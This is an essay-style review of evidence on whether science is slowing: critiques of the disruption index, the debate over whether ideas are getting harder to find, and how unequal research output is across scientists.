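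The critics concede that part of the measured decline remains for patents. In their preprint they called dataset artefacts "the hidden drivers" of the decline, but in the title of their published comment they say that artefacts "can partially drive" it. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, told his university, VUB in Brussels, that correcting the errors does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

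The two sides still disagree about how much of the decline in papers' disruptiveness is real. According to The Economist, Holst says his team reconstructed how the 2023 study used Web of Science, and Funk says the team did it improperly. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Web of Science is not open. Curry saw signs of a possible compromise in October 2026, but the dispute was not over.

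### Citation inflation

The index would have problems even with perfect records. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that scores fall over time simply because researchers publish more. Suppose the field in the battery example grows, and six more papers cite A but have no reason to cite P. R rises from 1 to 7, and P's score falls from 0.25 to 0.1, although P is just as important as before.

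Longer reference lists also lower scores. If W adds a courtesy citation to A, it moves from the first group to the second, which changes P's score in the original network from 0.25 to −0.25. Reference lists have grown a great deal, as Clancy notes, and most of the added references are to older work.

Petersen and colleagues analysed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and found that, after adjustments, the trend in disruptiveness was no larger than noise. The Economist reports that they also saw a possible rise between 2005 and 2015. But their data start after the steepest part of the decline reported in 2023, and they left out papers with fewer than ten references or more than a thousand citations. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* that these exclusions could hide disruptive work. Petersen and colleagues' study therefore weakens the case for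 a recent decline more than the case for one between 1945 and 1990.

Wu and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote the 2023 paper, list 105 studies of the question and report that a large majority found a decline. Many of these studies use the same databases and some version of the same index, so they share its faults and are not independent tests. The most useful studies don't rely on citations. For instance, one text analysis of American patents found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.

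Some of the other evidence is less convincing than its variety suggests. Researchers have found declines in the originality of mobile phones, cars, Japanese woodblock prints and Brazilian dance music. In the phone study, each company's first products scored highest. The first items in any collection have few recorded predecessors, so they may look original partly because the data begin with them. The general decline also has exceptions, including a rise in AI research after 2014 and a rebound in highly disruptive patents after 2008.

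### A falling average with as many breakthroughs

Even a real decline in the average would not mean fewer breakthroughs. In the imaginary battery field, researchers made ten discoveries every year while the number of papers rose from 1,000 to 8,000. If each discovery is reported in one paper that scores 1, and all other papers score 0, the average falls 87.5 percent, from 0.01 to 0.00125. If discoveries had doubled to twenty a year, the average would still have fallen 75 percent.

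Something like this may have happened in real science. In a study from the inventory, Li and colleagues (2025) analyzed 41 million papers. The share with a score above zero fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same for six decades. They describe this as consistent with the 2023 paper, which also says that breakthroughs still happen but are a shrinking share of the literature. If the number of papers published each year grew by about 5 percent annually over that period, it rose about fifteenfold, and the number with a score above zero would have risen roughly sixfold.

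A constant number of breakthroughs a year means that the total grows linearly. If progress means the number of breakthroughs, this counts against the claim that progress is exponential, but it doesn't suggest that science is declining. The index can't show whether today's breakthroughs are as large as those of 1965, because it measures how often later papers cite a paper instead of its references, not how much people learned from it. The Nobel survey does address size, and its results for physics are discouraging, but it covers only a handful of discoveries and stops before 1990.

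## Does each advance take more research effort than the last?

In almost every technology that economists have measured, maintaining the same percentage rate of improvement has taken more and more research effort. Economists disagree about why. Ideas may have become harder to find, or companies may be finding as many as ever while something else holds back growth.

To study this question, economists mostly take something that engineers or statisticians already measure, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and compare its growth rate with the research effort that went into it, rather than using citations. This tells us more about technology than about science, but it measures progress rather than papers.

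### Chips, crops and medicine

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as a growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. If 300 effective researchers improve a technology by 6 percent a year, each contributes 0.02 percentage points. If it later takes 600 to maintain that rate, research productivity has halved.

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by a scientist's wage. Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000 (all adjusted for inflation). The industry has 1,000 effective researchers in both years, even if it spends half the money on equipment and employs only 500 people.

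The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued for half a century, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk essay critical of Bloom and colleagues' conclusion, also gives their figures for crops and for the whole economy. The figures for the economy use total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

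| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | About 7% |
| Yields of major US crops | 1969–2009 | 6- to 24-fold, depending on the crop | About 4–8% |
| US total factor productivity | Since the 1930s | 20-fold | About 5% |

Crop yields kept growing by about 1.5 percent a year, so the range for crops follows from the rise in research effort. A fall of 5 percent a year halves research productivity about every fourteen years.

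One objection is that any single technology eventually runs into diminishing returns, and that progress comes from replacing it. Clancy cites Alexey Guzey and Eirik Rischel, who argue that people invented cars instead of breeding ever faster horses. Bloom and colleagues partly answer this with evidence from medicine, where antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy succeeded one another. If switching to new technologies kept research productive, years of life saved per clinical trial or per paper should have held steady, but they fell. Bloom and colleagues also studied companies, which can profit from any technology. Using measures such as sales and market value, they estimated that companies' research productivity fell by 8 to 10 percent a year. Sales are a poor measure of technology, though, because a company that enters a larger market sells more without inventing anything.

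### The ideas production function

Economists describe the relation between effort and progress with an ideas production function. A common form is

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β),

where

- A is the level of the technology, such as transistors per chip;
- S is research effort, such as the effective number of researchers;
- α is a constant that sets the scale;
- λ is how much extra effort adds. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41 percent;
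- β is how much harder further percentage gains become as the technology advances. If β is 0, they get no harder. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given effort produces.

In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, β is 0 and λ is 1, so a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever. This is close to Price's explanation of his law, in which each advance generates new advances at a constant rate. But Romer's model also implies that ten times as many researchers would make the economy grow ten times as fast. In 1995 Charles Jones, later one of Bloom's co-authors, pointed out that the number of researchers had risen enormously while growth had not. He proposed a positive β to explain this.

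When β is positive, steady exponential progress takes exponentially growing effort. Suppose A grows at a constant rate g. Then the right-hand side of the equation must stay constant too, so S^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. A^β grows at β times g, and S^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of S. Setting the two equal gives

growth rate of S = (β/λ) · g.

If research effort grows at a steady rate, the rate of progress settles at λ/β times that rate. Anyone who expects exponential progress to continue is therefore predicting, perhaps without noticing, that research effort will keep growing exponentially.

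The imaginary battery field works as an example. Its battery capacity doubled about every seven years while its workforce doubled every fifteen, so β/λ is 7/15, or a little under 0.5. Each doubling of capacity took 38 percent more researchers than the one before. Now suppose the field stops hiring in year 45, with 8,000 researchers, and that λ is 1. The next doubling takes just over eight years instead of seven, the one after that eleven, and the third sixteen. Progress continues, but it is no longer exponential. Starting from a level A₀ and a growth rate g₀, capacity now follows

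A(t) = A₀ · (1 + β · g₀ · t)^(1/β),

which in this case grows roughly with the square of time.

### Why chips and crops differ

The same calculation changes the order of the real cases. Research productivity fell about as steeply for chips as for the worst-affected crops, but chips improved more than twenty times as fast. Research effort on chips grew by 6.7 percent a year and density by about 35 percent (both as continuous rates), so β/λ was about 0.19. Each doubling of density took only about 14 percent more researchers than the last. Crop yields almost doubled in forty years while research effort rose 6- to 24-fold, so β/λ was between 3 and 5. A rate of decline in research productivity is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding rate of progress.

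Small increases in difficulty still add up. With λ at 1, a chip industry that had kept its research effort at the 1971 level would have needed about 250 years to make the improvements it made in 43 years. With λ at 0.5 and the same β/λ, it would have needed just under 100 years. Both versions fit the record of steady growth equally well, because steady growth can be used to estimate only the ratio of β to λ. Forecasters need a separate value for each to predict what happens when effort suddenly stops growing or jumps.

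*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) makes the more basic objection that the equation can fit any record perfectly if economists choose a new β for every period and industry, as they have to for chips and crops. The equation is therefore a convenient summary of the past, but a β estimated for one technology is weak evidence about another.

### Is constant percentage growth a fair standard?

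Some critics accept the data but question why a fixed research effort should be expected to produce a fixed percentage gain, as a comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* does. Clancy illustrates the disagreement with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant while yields rose from about 100 bushels an acre to about 150, or a fairly steady 1.5 bushels a year. The annual growth rate therefore fell from 1.5 to 1.0 percent. Bloom and colleagues would take this as evidence that ideas were getting harder to find, while others would say that the same effort added the same 1.5 bushels every year.

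This is the case where β is 1 in the equation, so constant effort produces constant absolute gains. If β is between 0 and 1, absolute gains grow but percentage gains shrink, and if β is above 1, both shrink. The corn example gives a much lower β than the 3 to 5 above because it uses total agricultural research, which was flat, rather than research aimed at raising particular crops' yields, which rose sharply. Which count is right depends on how much general agricultural research helps corn, which nobody can determine from a budget.

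Percentage growth still matters because, in standard growth models, incomes rise at a steady percentage rate only if technology does. If a country's technology improves by the same absolute amount every year, its income grows by a smaller percentage each year.

### More patents per dollar

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, so they can mistake anything else that slows growth for a shortage of ideas. If plant breeders keep producing better seeds but farmers are slow to buy them, yields stagnate and breeding research appears less productive than it is. Total factor productivity has the same weakness. Clancy cites Dietrich Vollrath, who attributes part of its slowdown since 2000 to consumers spending more on services and workers moving around the country less.

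Fort and colleagues therefore asked separately how many ideas companies get from their research, using patents to count ideas, and how much growth follows from those ideas. They linked US patents to census records of nearly all private American employers from 1977 to 2021. Over that period, research spending roughly tripled after adjusting for inflation, while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, which is the same puzzle that Bloom and colleagues found.

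But patents per dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Earlier economists had found a decline, and Fort and colleagues find one too when they look only at publicly listed companies, whose share of patents fell from 63 percent to 55 percent over the period. Fort and colleagues adjusted for inflation using consumer prices, which increase more slowly than scientists' pay when real wages are rising. Dividing by wages instead, as Bloom and colleagues do, would have made research effort grow less and patents per unit of effort grow more.

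Patenting also became more responsive to research spending. In the late 1970s, a company that raised its research spending by 10 percent later got about 2.5 percent more patents. By the 2010s, the same increase was followed by 4.6 percent more. These figures compare each company with itself at other times, so they don't merely reflect inventive companies spending more. They don't prove that spending caused the extra patents, because a company with a promising new technology may both spend more and patent more.

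The results are less clear when Fort and colleagues estimate the change in patenting common to all companies from one five-year period to the next, after accounting for each company's own research. If a growing stock of knowledge makes discovery harder for everyone, patenting should decline in these estimates. Only two of the 18 versions of the analysis show a statistically significant long-run decline, but one of them is the most direct version, which compares patents granted with research spending. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that this result gives some support to the idea that patents have become harder to get. The method could account for part of that decline, because it estimates patenting in each period at a fixed, very low level of research, and this estimate tends to drop when the line relating patents to spending gets steeper.

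### How much growth follows from patents

Companies whose stock of patents grows faster also tend to grow faster, and this link has not weakened. In the late 1970s, companies whose patent stock grew 10 percentage points more over five years tended to have 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. By 2012–2017, the difference had risen to 3.7 points.

The part of growth that patents do not predict rose until the early 1990s, then fell steadily, and by the 2010s it was back near its level of the late 1970s. Fort and colleagues conclude that growth, not ideas, has become harder to find. They suspect that companies now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large firms are better at keeping rivals out, but they leave that for others to test.

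The Asterisk essay makes a more confident case that markets are to blame. It cites a finding by Ryan Decker and colleagues that American firms were improving their productivity as fast as before on average, but the more productive ones were losing market share to the less productive. An economy can stagnate this way even with plenty of good ideas. The essay also reports that the stock market's valuation of the average new patent has fallen, and takes this as a sign that the market rewards good technology less. The valuation could equally have fallen because investors correctly judged that the average patent contained a smaller idea.

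### What rising patent counts can show

The two sides' findings are easier to reconcile than their titles are. Bloom and colleagues divide the growth rate of technology by effort, whereas the patent ratio divides the number of new ideas by effort. If A is the stock of ideas, the number of new ones each year is A times its growth rate, or

α · S^λ · A^(1−β).

With λ at 1, new ideas per unit of effort are therefore proportional to A^(1−β), which rises as knowledge accumulates if β is below 1. A rise in patents per dollar is evidence against a β above 1, but not evidence that β is 0.

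Suppose the stock of ideas quadrupled over the period. In Romer's model, each researcher would then produce four times as many ideas as before. If each researcher actually produced 1.5 times as many, β would be about 0.7. Each new idea would take less effort than before, but increasing the stock by a given percentage would take more, so steady growth in the stock would still require exponentially growing effort.

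Fort and colleagues note that their results predict more patents from more research but don't guarantee a faster growth rate of patents. They also report that the growth rate of the country's whole stock of patents increased over the period, which is hard to reconcile with a large β. But research spending tripled, so with β at 0, the growth rate should have tripled if λ is 1, or risen by 73 percent if λ is 0.5. Their sales figures don't show a strong upward trend either. The growth that patents predict for the companies holding them varied between 1 and 4 percentage points per five-year period, and it was 2 points in each of the last two periods.

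### Do patents measure ideas?

Patents are a more direct measure of ideas than economic growth, but companies keep many inventions secret, and a patent on a trivial change counts as much as one on the telephone. If companies began to file more patents for the same invention, or the patent office became more lenient, patents per research dollar would rise without any more ideas. The mix of patents has changed too. Manufacturers' share fell from more than 70 percent in the 1970s to 30 percent by the 2010s, as the share held by companies in information and professional services grew.

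Fort and colleagues use two measures of patent quality to deal with this. One counts citations from other companies' patents within five years. The other identifies "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Citations per research dollar rose and then flattened. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged during the computer and internet boom, then fell sharply, but ended higher than they began. Textual novelty is also an imperfect measure, since new vocabulary spreads quickly in a fashionable field, but it would be odd for both measures to rise if patents were steadily becoming worthless.

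Fort and colleagues also argue that if patents had deteriorated, the link between patents and company growth would have weakened, but it became stronger. This is their best reply, but it concerns a patent's value to the company that owns it, which can be high even if the patent mainly helps that company take customers from a competitor. It also leaves out ideas that nobody patents, including most of basic science. Fort and colleagues concede that these ideas could matter most for growth and could be getting scarcer.

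### Higher returns and shorter lives

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, measure revenue instead of patents. Using census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they estimate how much extra revenue a company gets from a larger stock of past research, and find that the return on an additional dollar of research has doubled since the 1970s. The result holds whether they assume that research loses 10 or 30 percent of its value each year.

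They also doubt that managers could have overlooked a fall in research productivity of 8 to 10 percent a year, and ask why companies kept increasing their research budgets if the fall was real. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a growing company may sensibly pay more and more for the same percentage gain. A 1 percent improvement is worth ten times as much on a product that sells ten times as much.

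Ando and colleagues think obsolescence explains why growth did not rise even though each dollar of research earned more. A company should keep adding research until the return on the last dollar just covers its yearly cost, which consists of interest, the after-tax price of research, and the value that old research loses as rivals overtake it. Interest rates and after-tax prices both fell, yet returns doubled, so they infer that research is losing its value faster. Their example is VisiCalc, the spreadsheet program that led its market from 1979 until Lotus replaced it a few years later.

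Faster obsolescence can cancel out much of a company's research effort. A company that spends $100 million a year on research that loses 10 percent of its value annually builds up a stock worth $1 billion. If the research loses 30 percent annually, the same spending sustains a stock of only $333 million. Inferring obsolescence by elimination is a little fragile, because an overlooked cost would look like obsolescence. But Ando and colleagues also find that companies cut their own research when rivals do more, and that this effect has grown since 1990.

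Their results do not conflict with what Bloom and colleagues measured, despite the subtitle "Ideas are not getting harder to find". When Lotus overtook VisiCalc, Lotus's research earned an excellent return, but part of it came from sales that VisiCalc lost. The economy gained only the amount by which the new program was better. In a later abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), they accept that because of obsolescence, more research need not speed up overall productivity growth.

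### What the sides agree on

Clancy found few exceptions to the rule that progress at a constant percentage rate takes more and more research. Studies of firms in China and Germany found the same pattern as the American studies, and most results from a comparison across countries and industries between 1996 and 2015 also fit it. He adds that nobody in this literature has counted ideas themselves, and that it isn't clear how anyone could.

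It is unclear why research productivity has fallen. Each further percentage gain may simply be harder to achieve than the last. The cause may instead be changes in people and institutions. Companies do less basic science than they used to, scientists have got older, and the average ability of researchers may have fallen as their numbers grew. Lower research productivity does not mean that technology has stagnated, because research effort also grew. In chips, it grew enough to keep transistor counts doubling at the same rate.

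The criticism from patents and markets applies much less to chips than to the economy as a whole, where management, regulation and competition all affect how much an invention raises measured productivity. Weak competition or slow adoption might reduce what society gains from a denser chip, but it's hard to see how either would make that chip take 18 times as much research to develop. The case that percentage gains get harder is therefore stronger for technologies that engineers measure directly than for national growth.

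The difference between ideas and growth matters for policy. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the remedy is more researchers, or better ones, and AI might supply them. But research effort would have to keep growing. With β/λ at 3, effort that grows by 1 percent a year sustains progress of only a third of a percent a year. If Fort and colleagues are right, the obstacles are in turning ideas into growth. Coughter mentions start-ups that can't find early customers and manufacturers that can't find skilled technicians. More ideas would probably still help, since companies whose patent stocks grow faster still tend to see faster growth in sales per worker, but they wouldn't restore the growth lost for other reasons.

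## How much of the output comes from a small share of researchers?

The most productive tenth of researchers write about half of all papers, and the top 1 percent write roughly 10 to 20 percent. The figures are similar for chemists in the early twentieth century and Polish scientists in recent decades. Claims of much greater concentration usually rely on a rule of thumb that doesn't fit the data, or on counting a joint paper in full for each coauthor.

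### Lotka's law

Lotka's chemistry data cover the 6,891 authors whose surnames began with A or B in the index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916. When he plotted the number of authors against the number of papers on logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a straight line with a slope of about −2. This gives what later researchers called Lotka's law:

share of authors with n papers = C / n².

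A quarter as many authors have two papers as have one, and a ninth as many have three. The shares must add up to 1, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so C, the share of authors with one paper, is 6/π², or about 61 percent.

| Papers | Chemists | Physicists | Lotka's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9% | 59.2% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

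The exponents that fitted best were 1.89 for the chemists and 2.02 for the physicists.

Lotka reported how many chemists had written each number of papers, and the shares given here are calculated from his table. The chemists wrote 22,939 papers in all. The top 1 percent of them wrote 16 percent of the papers, the top 8.8 percent wrote half, and the top 10 percent wrote 53 percent.

The chemist Abderhalden had 346 papers in ten years, or about one every eleven days. Lotka noted that nobody produces that much unassisted. Lotka credited each joint paper to its senior author alone, so the head of a laboratory could get the credit for work that assistants had helped with.

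The physics list, which contains only outstanding contributions, is slightly less concentrated. The top tenth of its 1,325 people made 44 percent of the contributions. Because the list leaves out every physicist who never made an outstanding contribution, these people would be much less than a tenth of everyone who worked in physics.

Researchers have tested Lotka's law many times since. Nicholls (1989), in *Bibliometric modeling processes and the empirical validity of Lotka's Law*, judged most of the tests inconclusive and impossible to compare, because researchers fitted the curve in different ways. Some recent tests are also careless. *MASLD and sarcopenia research (2012–2025)*, which covers research on fatty liver disease and muscle loss, reports that authors in this field closely follow the 1/n² curve, but also that more than 85 percent of them wrote only one paper, when the curve predicts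 61 percent. In a small, new field, most authors probably work mainly in other fields, and the count omits their papers there.

### Price's square root law

Price's rule of thumb was that half of a field's papers come from a group of authors whose size is the square root of the total number of authors. It fails badly for Lotka's 6,891 chemists, because the top 83 (the square root of 6,891) wrote only 18 percent of the papers.

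A field with 10,000 authors shows how far apart the two laws are. Price's law gives half of the papers to 100 people, or 1 percent. For Lotka's law, suppose that nobody writes more than 100 papers. Some limit is necessary, because under an exact 1/n² law the average number of papers per author is infinite. The calculation then goes as follows:

- The number of authors with n papers is K/n². The series 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/100² adds up to 1.635, so K is 10,000 / 1.635, or 6,116.
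- Authors with n papers each write n · K/n², or K/n, papers between them. The series 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100 adds up to 5.187, so the field has 6,116 × 5.187, or about 31,700, papers.
- Authors with seven papers or fewer write 6,116 × 2.593, or about 15,900, which is half of the total.
- The other half comes from authors with eight papers or more. There are 6,116 × (1.6350 − 1.5118), or about 753, of them, which is 7.5 percent.

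The top 100 authors write about 19 percent of the papers in this field. They could not write half, because that would take an average of 159 papers each, and the limit is 100 papers per author.

Lotka's law roughly implies Price's law if there is almost no limit on how many papers one author can write. In the same field of 10,000 authors, if each could write up to 10,000 papers, about 80 people would produce half of the total, which is close to Price's 100. The square root law therefore holds only if the most prolific author has about as many papers as the field has authors. Abderhalden, with 346 papers, had far fewer than that.

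The law also contradicts itself when fields merge, as the blog post *Price's law is not intensive* (2021) points out. If two separate fields each have 10,000 authors and the same distribution of papers, and 100 people write half of the papers in each, then 200 people write half of the combined literature. Under the law, that number should be 141, the square root of 20,000, so the law can't hold for both the separate fields and the combined one.

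Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution*, worked out a probability distribution that satisfies Price's square root law exactly, and found no evidence that authors' output follows it. In 1988, Paul Nicholls tested the law on author counts and rejected it.

Researchers who survey a field's literature still use the law to decide whether the field has a mature core of authors. They often multiply the square root of the most prolific author's paper count by 0.749 and call everyone with more papers than that a core author. *Dispersion and Disparity*, a survey of research on climate change communication, identifies 16 core authors this way and finds that they wrote 5.7 percent of the papers. It concludes that the field has no large and stable core, though this result may reflect a flaw in the rule.

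*A Bibliometric Analysis of Nurses' Job Satisfaction From 2004 to 2023* concludes that its field has a core of prolific authors, who wrote 63.1 percent of the papers. It counts authors as core if they wrote at least about two papers, a threshold based on the assumption that the most prolific author wrote six. But elsewhere it credits one author with 46, which would have raised the threshold to about five and made the core much smaller. *Global trends and thematic evolution in online consultation with digital health technologies* reports that 309 of 14,660 authors wrote about 24 percent of the papers. Price's law predicts that only 121 would write half.

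### Counts of whole countries and databases

The top 1 percent of Polish scientists wrote about 10 percent of Polish papers and the top 10 percent wrote about half, according to a 2024 study that Marek Kwiek and Wojciech Roszka summarise in their later work on top journals. Those shares did not change over three decades. Kwiek had earlier found that the top 10 percent wrote about half of the papers in 11 European countries, a pattern that Kwiek and Roszka (2026) call the 10/50 rule in *Success in Science*. The shares can stay the same even if the people in the top group change.

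Kwiek and Roszka's 2026 study of top journals covers 144,314 Polish scientists and 433,546 articles in 15 disciplines from 1992 to 2021. The most productive tenth of scientists differed from the rest almost entirely in how much they published in the most prestigious 10 percent of journals. In middling and low-ranked journals, the two groups differed little. This counts against the suspicion that the most prolific authors rank highly by publishing many weak papers. But the study weights productivity by journal prestige, so publishing in top journals helps to put a scientist in the top tenth.

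Ioannidis and colleagues defined their core 1 percent as researchers who published at least one paper every year. Of these 150,608 researchers, 68,221 published at least two papers every year, 15,464 at least five and 3,269 at least ten.

The 1 percent is a share of all 15 million authors, 58 percent of whom published in only one of the sixteen years. Many of these were probably students who wrote one paper and left. Leaving out everyone who published in only one year raises the core's share from 1 percent to 2.4 percent. The core also excludes anyone who started a career in 1997 or retired in 2010, however much they published.

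Some of the apparent one-time authors may be duplicate records of other scientists, because a database that fails to match two spellings of a name counts one scientist as two less productive ones. This makes output look more concentrated by adding authors with few papers. Ioannidis and colleagues checked 20 random records from outside the core by hand. Thirteen clearly belonged to authors with no other record, two belonged to authors whose papers were split among several records, and five had names too common to be sure about.

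Akbaritabar, Castro Torres and Larivière (2024), in *A global perspective on social stratification in science*, grouped 8.2 million authors by the time since their first paper, to avoid comparing professors with students. They then used an algorithm to sort the authors in each field and career-stage group into six classes, based on 12 measures including papers, citations, co-authors and moves between institutions. Among authors 15 to 20 years into their careers, the share in the top class ranged from 6 percent in the humanities to 19 percent in the natural sciences. In agricultural science, the top 18 percent had more than 55 percent of the internationally co-authored papers, while the bottom 28 percent had less than 5 percent.

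Akbaritabar and colleagues conclude that the 80/20 rule, by which a fifth of the people produce four-fifths of the output, does not hold. The top class fell short of 80 percent on every measure they compared. But their method makes a lower figure likely, because authors who rank highest on a mixture of 12 measures will have a smaller share of the papers than an equally large group chosen for having the most papers. The size of the top class also depends partly on the choice to have the algorithm produce six classes.

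### Counting joint papers

The three common ways to calculate a group's share of joint papers can give very different answers. The imaginary battery field had 1,000 researchers and 1,000 papers a year, and ten laboratory heads signed 40 papers each. Suppose each of those 400 papers has four authors (the head and three members of the laboratory) and each of the other 600 has two.

| Method | Calculation | Share of the ten heads |
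|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one of them as an author | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
| Full counting: each author gets one credit per paper | 400 / (1,600 + 1,200) | 14% |
| Fractional counting: the authors of a paper divide one credit equally | (400 × ¼) / 1,000 | 10% |

The top 1 percent of researchers in this field can account for 40, 14 or 10 percent of the output, even though the research is the same.

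The 41.7 percent that Ioannidis and colleagues report is the first kind of share. Their averages also give an estimate of the second. Members of the core averaged 122.7 papers each, or about 18.5 million credits in total. The other 15 million authors averaged 4.9 each, or about 73.5 million. Under full counting, the core's share is therefore about 20 percent, less than half of the reported figure.

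Many of the papers with more than a thousand citations may include a core member simply because they have long author lists, which makes the 87.1 percent figure less remarkable too. If core members filled a fifth of all author positions at random, a paper with ten authors would have an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one. Core members tend to work together, which lowers that chance.

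Ioannidis and colleagues compared people who had published the same number of papers. Among those with more than about 50 papers, core authors, who had published every year, had more citations than those who had skipped years. Below 50 papers, core authors had no more citations than people who had missed a single year.

Ruiz-Castillo and Costas (2014), in *The Skewness of Scientific Productivity*, criticise Ioannidis and colleagues for not explaining how they assigned responsibility for joint papers. Their own study covers 7.7 million articles from 2003 to 2011 and 9.6 million authors in 30 fields. Its main results use full counting, which inflates the number of articles by counting each one once for every author. Counting articles once for each field they belong to raises the total to 10.4 million, and then counting them once for each author raises it to 48.2 million. Some physics and astronomy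 articles have more than 3,000 authors, and under full counting one of them creates as many credits as a thousand articles with three authors each.

They then repeated the analysis with fractional counting, which divides the credit for each article among its authors, and the distributions were essentially as skewed as before. The shape was also very similar across fields, though the average number of authors per article ranged from 1.7 to 5.3. Co-authorship therefore explains much of the gap between 20 and 40 percent, but most of the underlying inequality remains.

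Fractional counting also fails to measure how much each author contributed, as any method that only counts names must. On a paper with four authors, it gives a quarter of the credit each to the professor who conceived the project and the student who labelled the samples. It gives too much credit to a laboratory head who only raised the money and too little to one who had the decisive idea.

### A growing share of citations

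Citations are more concentrated than papers, and their concentration has increased. Nielsen and Andersen studied about 26 million articles from 2000 to 2015 by 4 million authors in 118 disciplines of the natural and medical sciences, according to University of Copenhagen's *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'*. The most cited 1 percent of authors received 14 percent of citations in 2000 and 21 percent in 2015.

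Growth in the number of authors or in the journals a database covers could distort such a comparison, so Nielsen and Andersen repeated the calculation with random samples the size of the 2000 author population and with a fixed set of journals. They also treated physics and astronomy separately, where very large teams are common. Inequality rose strongly in clinical medicine but barely changed in chemistry and mathematics.

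Larger teams are a likely cause of the rise, which came as collaboration and the number of authors per paper were both increasing, according to Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021). Suppose a professor has ten former students who each write a paper that receives 50 citations. If they each add the professor as a coauthor, the professor gains 500 citations under full counting, and each student still has 50. In Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite*, Nielsen and Andersen also point to big data and better measurements, but they say more research is needed to establish the link.

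If top scientists receive a rising share of citations, it could mean that they are increasingly outperforming the rest, or that readers with too much to read are relying on familiar names. Telling these apart requires evidence of what later researchers actually used, and citation counts per author don't show that.

### Why output is so unequal

Scientists' output is more unequal than height or test scores, which follow a bell curve in which nobody is ten times the average. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley suggested that this is because a researcher has to do several things well to publish a paper. He listed eight, including finding a good problem, making progress on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop, and writing it up. If output is proportional to the product of these abilities, someone who is 50 percent better than a colleague at all eight will publish about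 26 times as much (1.5⁸). Someone who is half as good at just one, and equal at the rest, will publish half as much.

Shockley's model treats a researcher's output as the product of many factors, so the logarithm of output is the sum of the factors' logarithms. Sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, so the model predicts that the logarithm of output follows one. Shockley found roughly this pattern in the publication records of large research laboratories.

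The model can produce the observed shares with fairly ordinary differences between people in each ability. The top tenth write half of the papers if the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 1.28. If eight independent abilities contribute equally to that spread, the logarithm of each has a standard deviation of 1.28 / √8, or 0.45. A person one standard deviation above the median in one ability is then about 57 percent better at it than the median person (e^0.45 ≈ 1.57). With the same spread in output, the top 1 percent write 15 percent of the papers, close to the 16 percent among Lotka's chemists.

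A second explanation, which sociologists call cumulative advantage, doesn't depend on differences in ability. Early success brings recognition, money and students, which make later success more likely. *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (Price, 1976) illustrates this with identical urns, which can stand for researchers. Each urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Drawing a red ball is a success, such as publishing a paper. The red ball goes back with an extra red one, so the chance of another success rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then to 3/4, and so on. Drawing from an urn stops when a black ball comes up.

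With 10,000 urns, half fail on the first draw. Two-thirds of the remaining 5,000 succeed again, which leaves 3,333 with at least two successes, and three-quarters of those succeed a third time, which leaves 2,500. In general, of N urns, N/(n + 1) have at least n successes, and

N / ((n + 1)(n + 2))

have exactly n. That makes 1,667 urns with one success and 833 with two, while 100 urns have 99 or more. For large n, the formula is almost the same as N/n², which is Lotka's law. An observer who saw only the final scores might conclude that the top 100 urns had a special talent for producing red balls.

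So the skew in output can't by itself show that a few scientists are much more able than the rest. Lotka had already warned that we can infer almost nothing about the causes from the shape of the curve. A better test is to follow scientists as they age. If early success leads to more success, a fairly equal group should grow more unequal over time. Kwiek and Roszka report that Paul Allison and John Stewart found support for this in 1974 by comparing scientists of different ages, and that Allison and colleagues followed real cohorts in 1982. But cumulative advantage could not explain the differences among the youngest scientists, who had had little time to build up an advantage. Some people seem to start out more productive, whether because of talent, drive or a better first laboratory.

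Akbaritabar and colleagues also found that authors with longer careers published more papers per year of career. This fits cumulative advantage, but it could equally arise because the least productive researchers leave early, which raises the average of those who remain without anyone becoming more productive.

In 2016, Roberta Sinatra and colleagues tried to separate luck from lasting differences between scientists. They found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be any of the papers they published, whether the first, the twentieth or the last. Scientists tend to publish their most cited papers early in life mainly because they publish more papers then.

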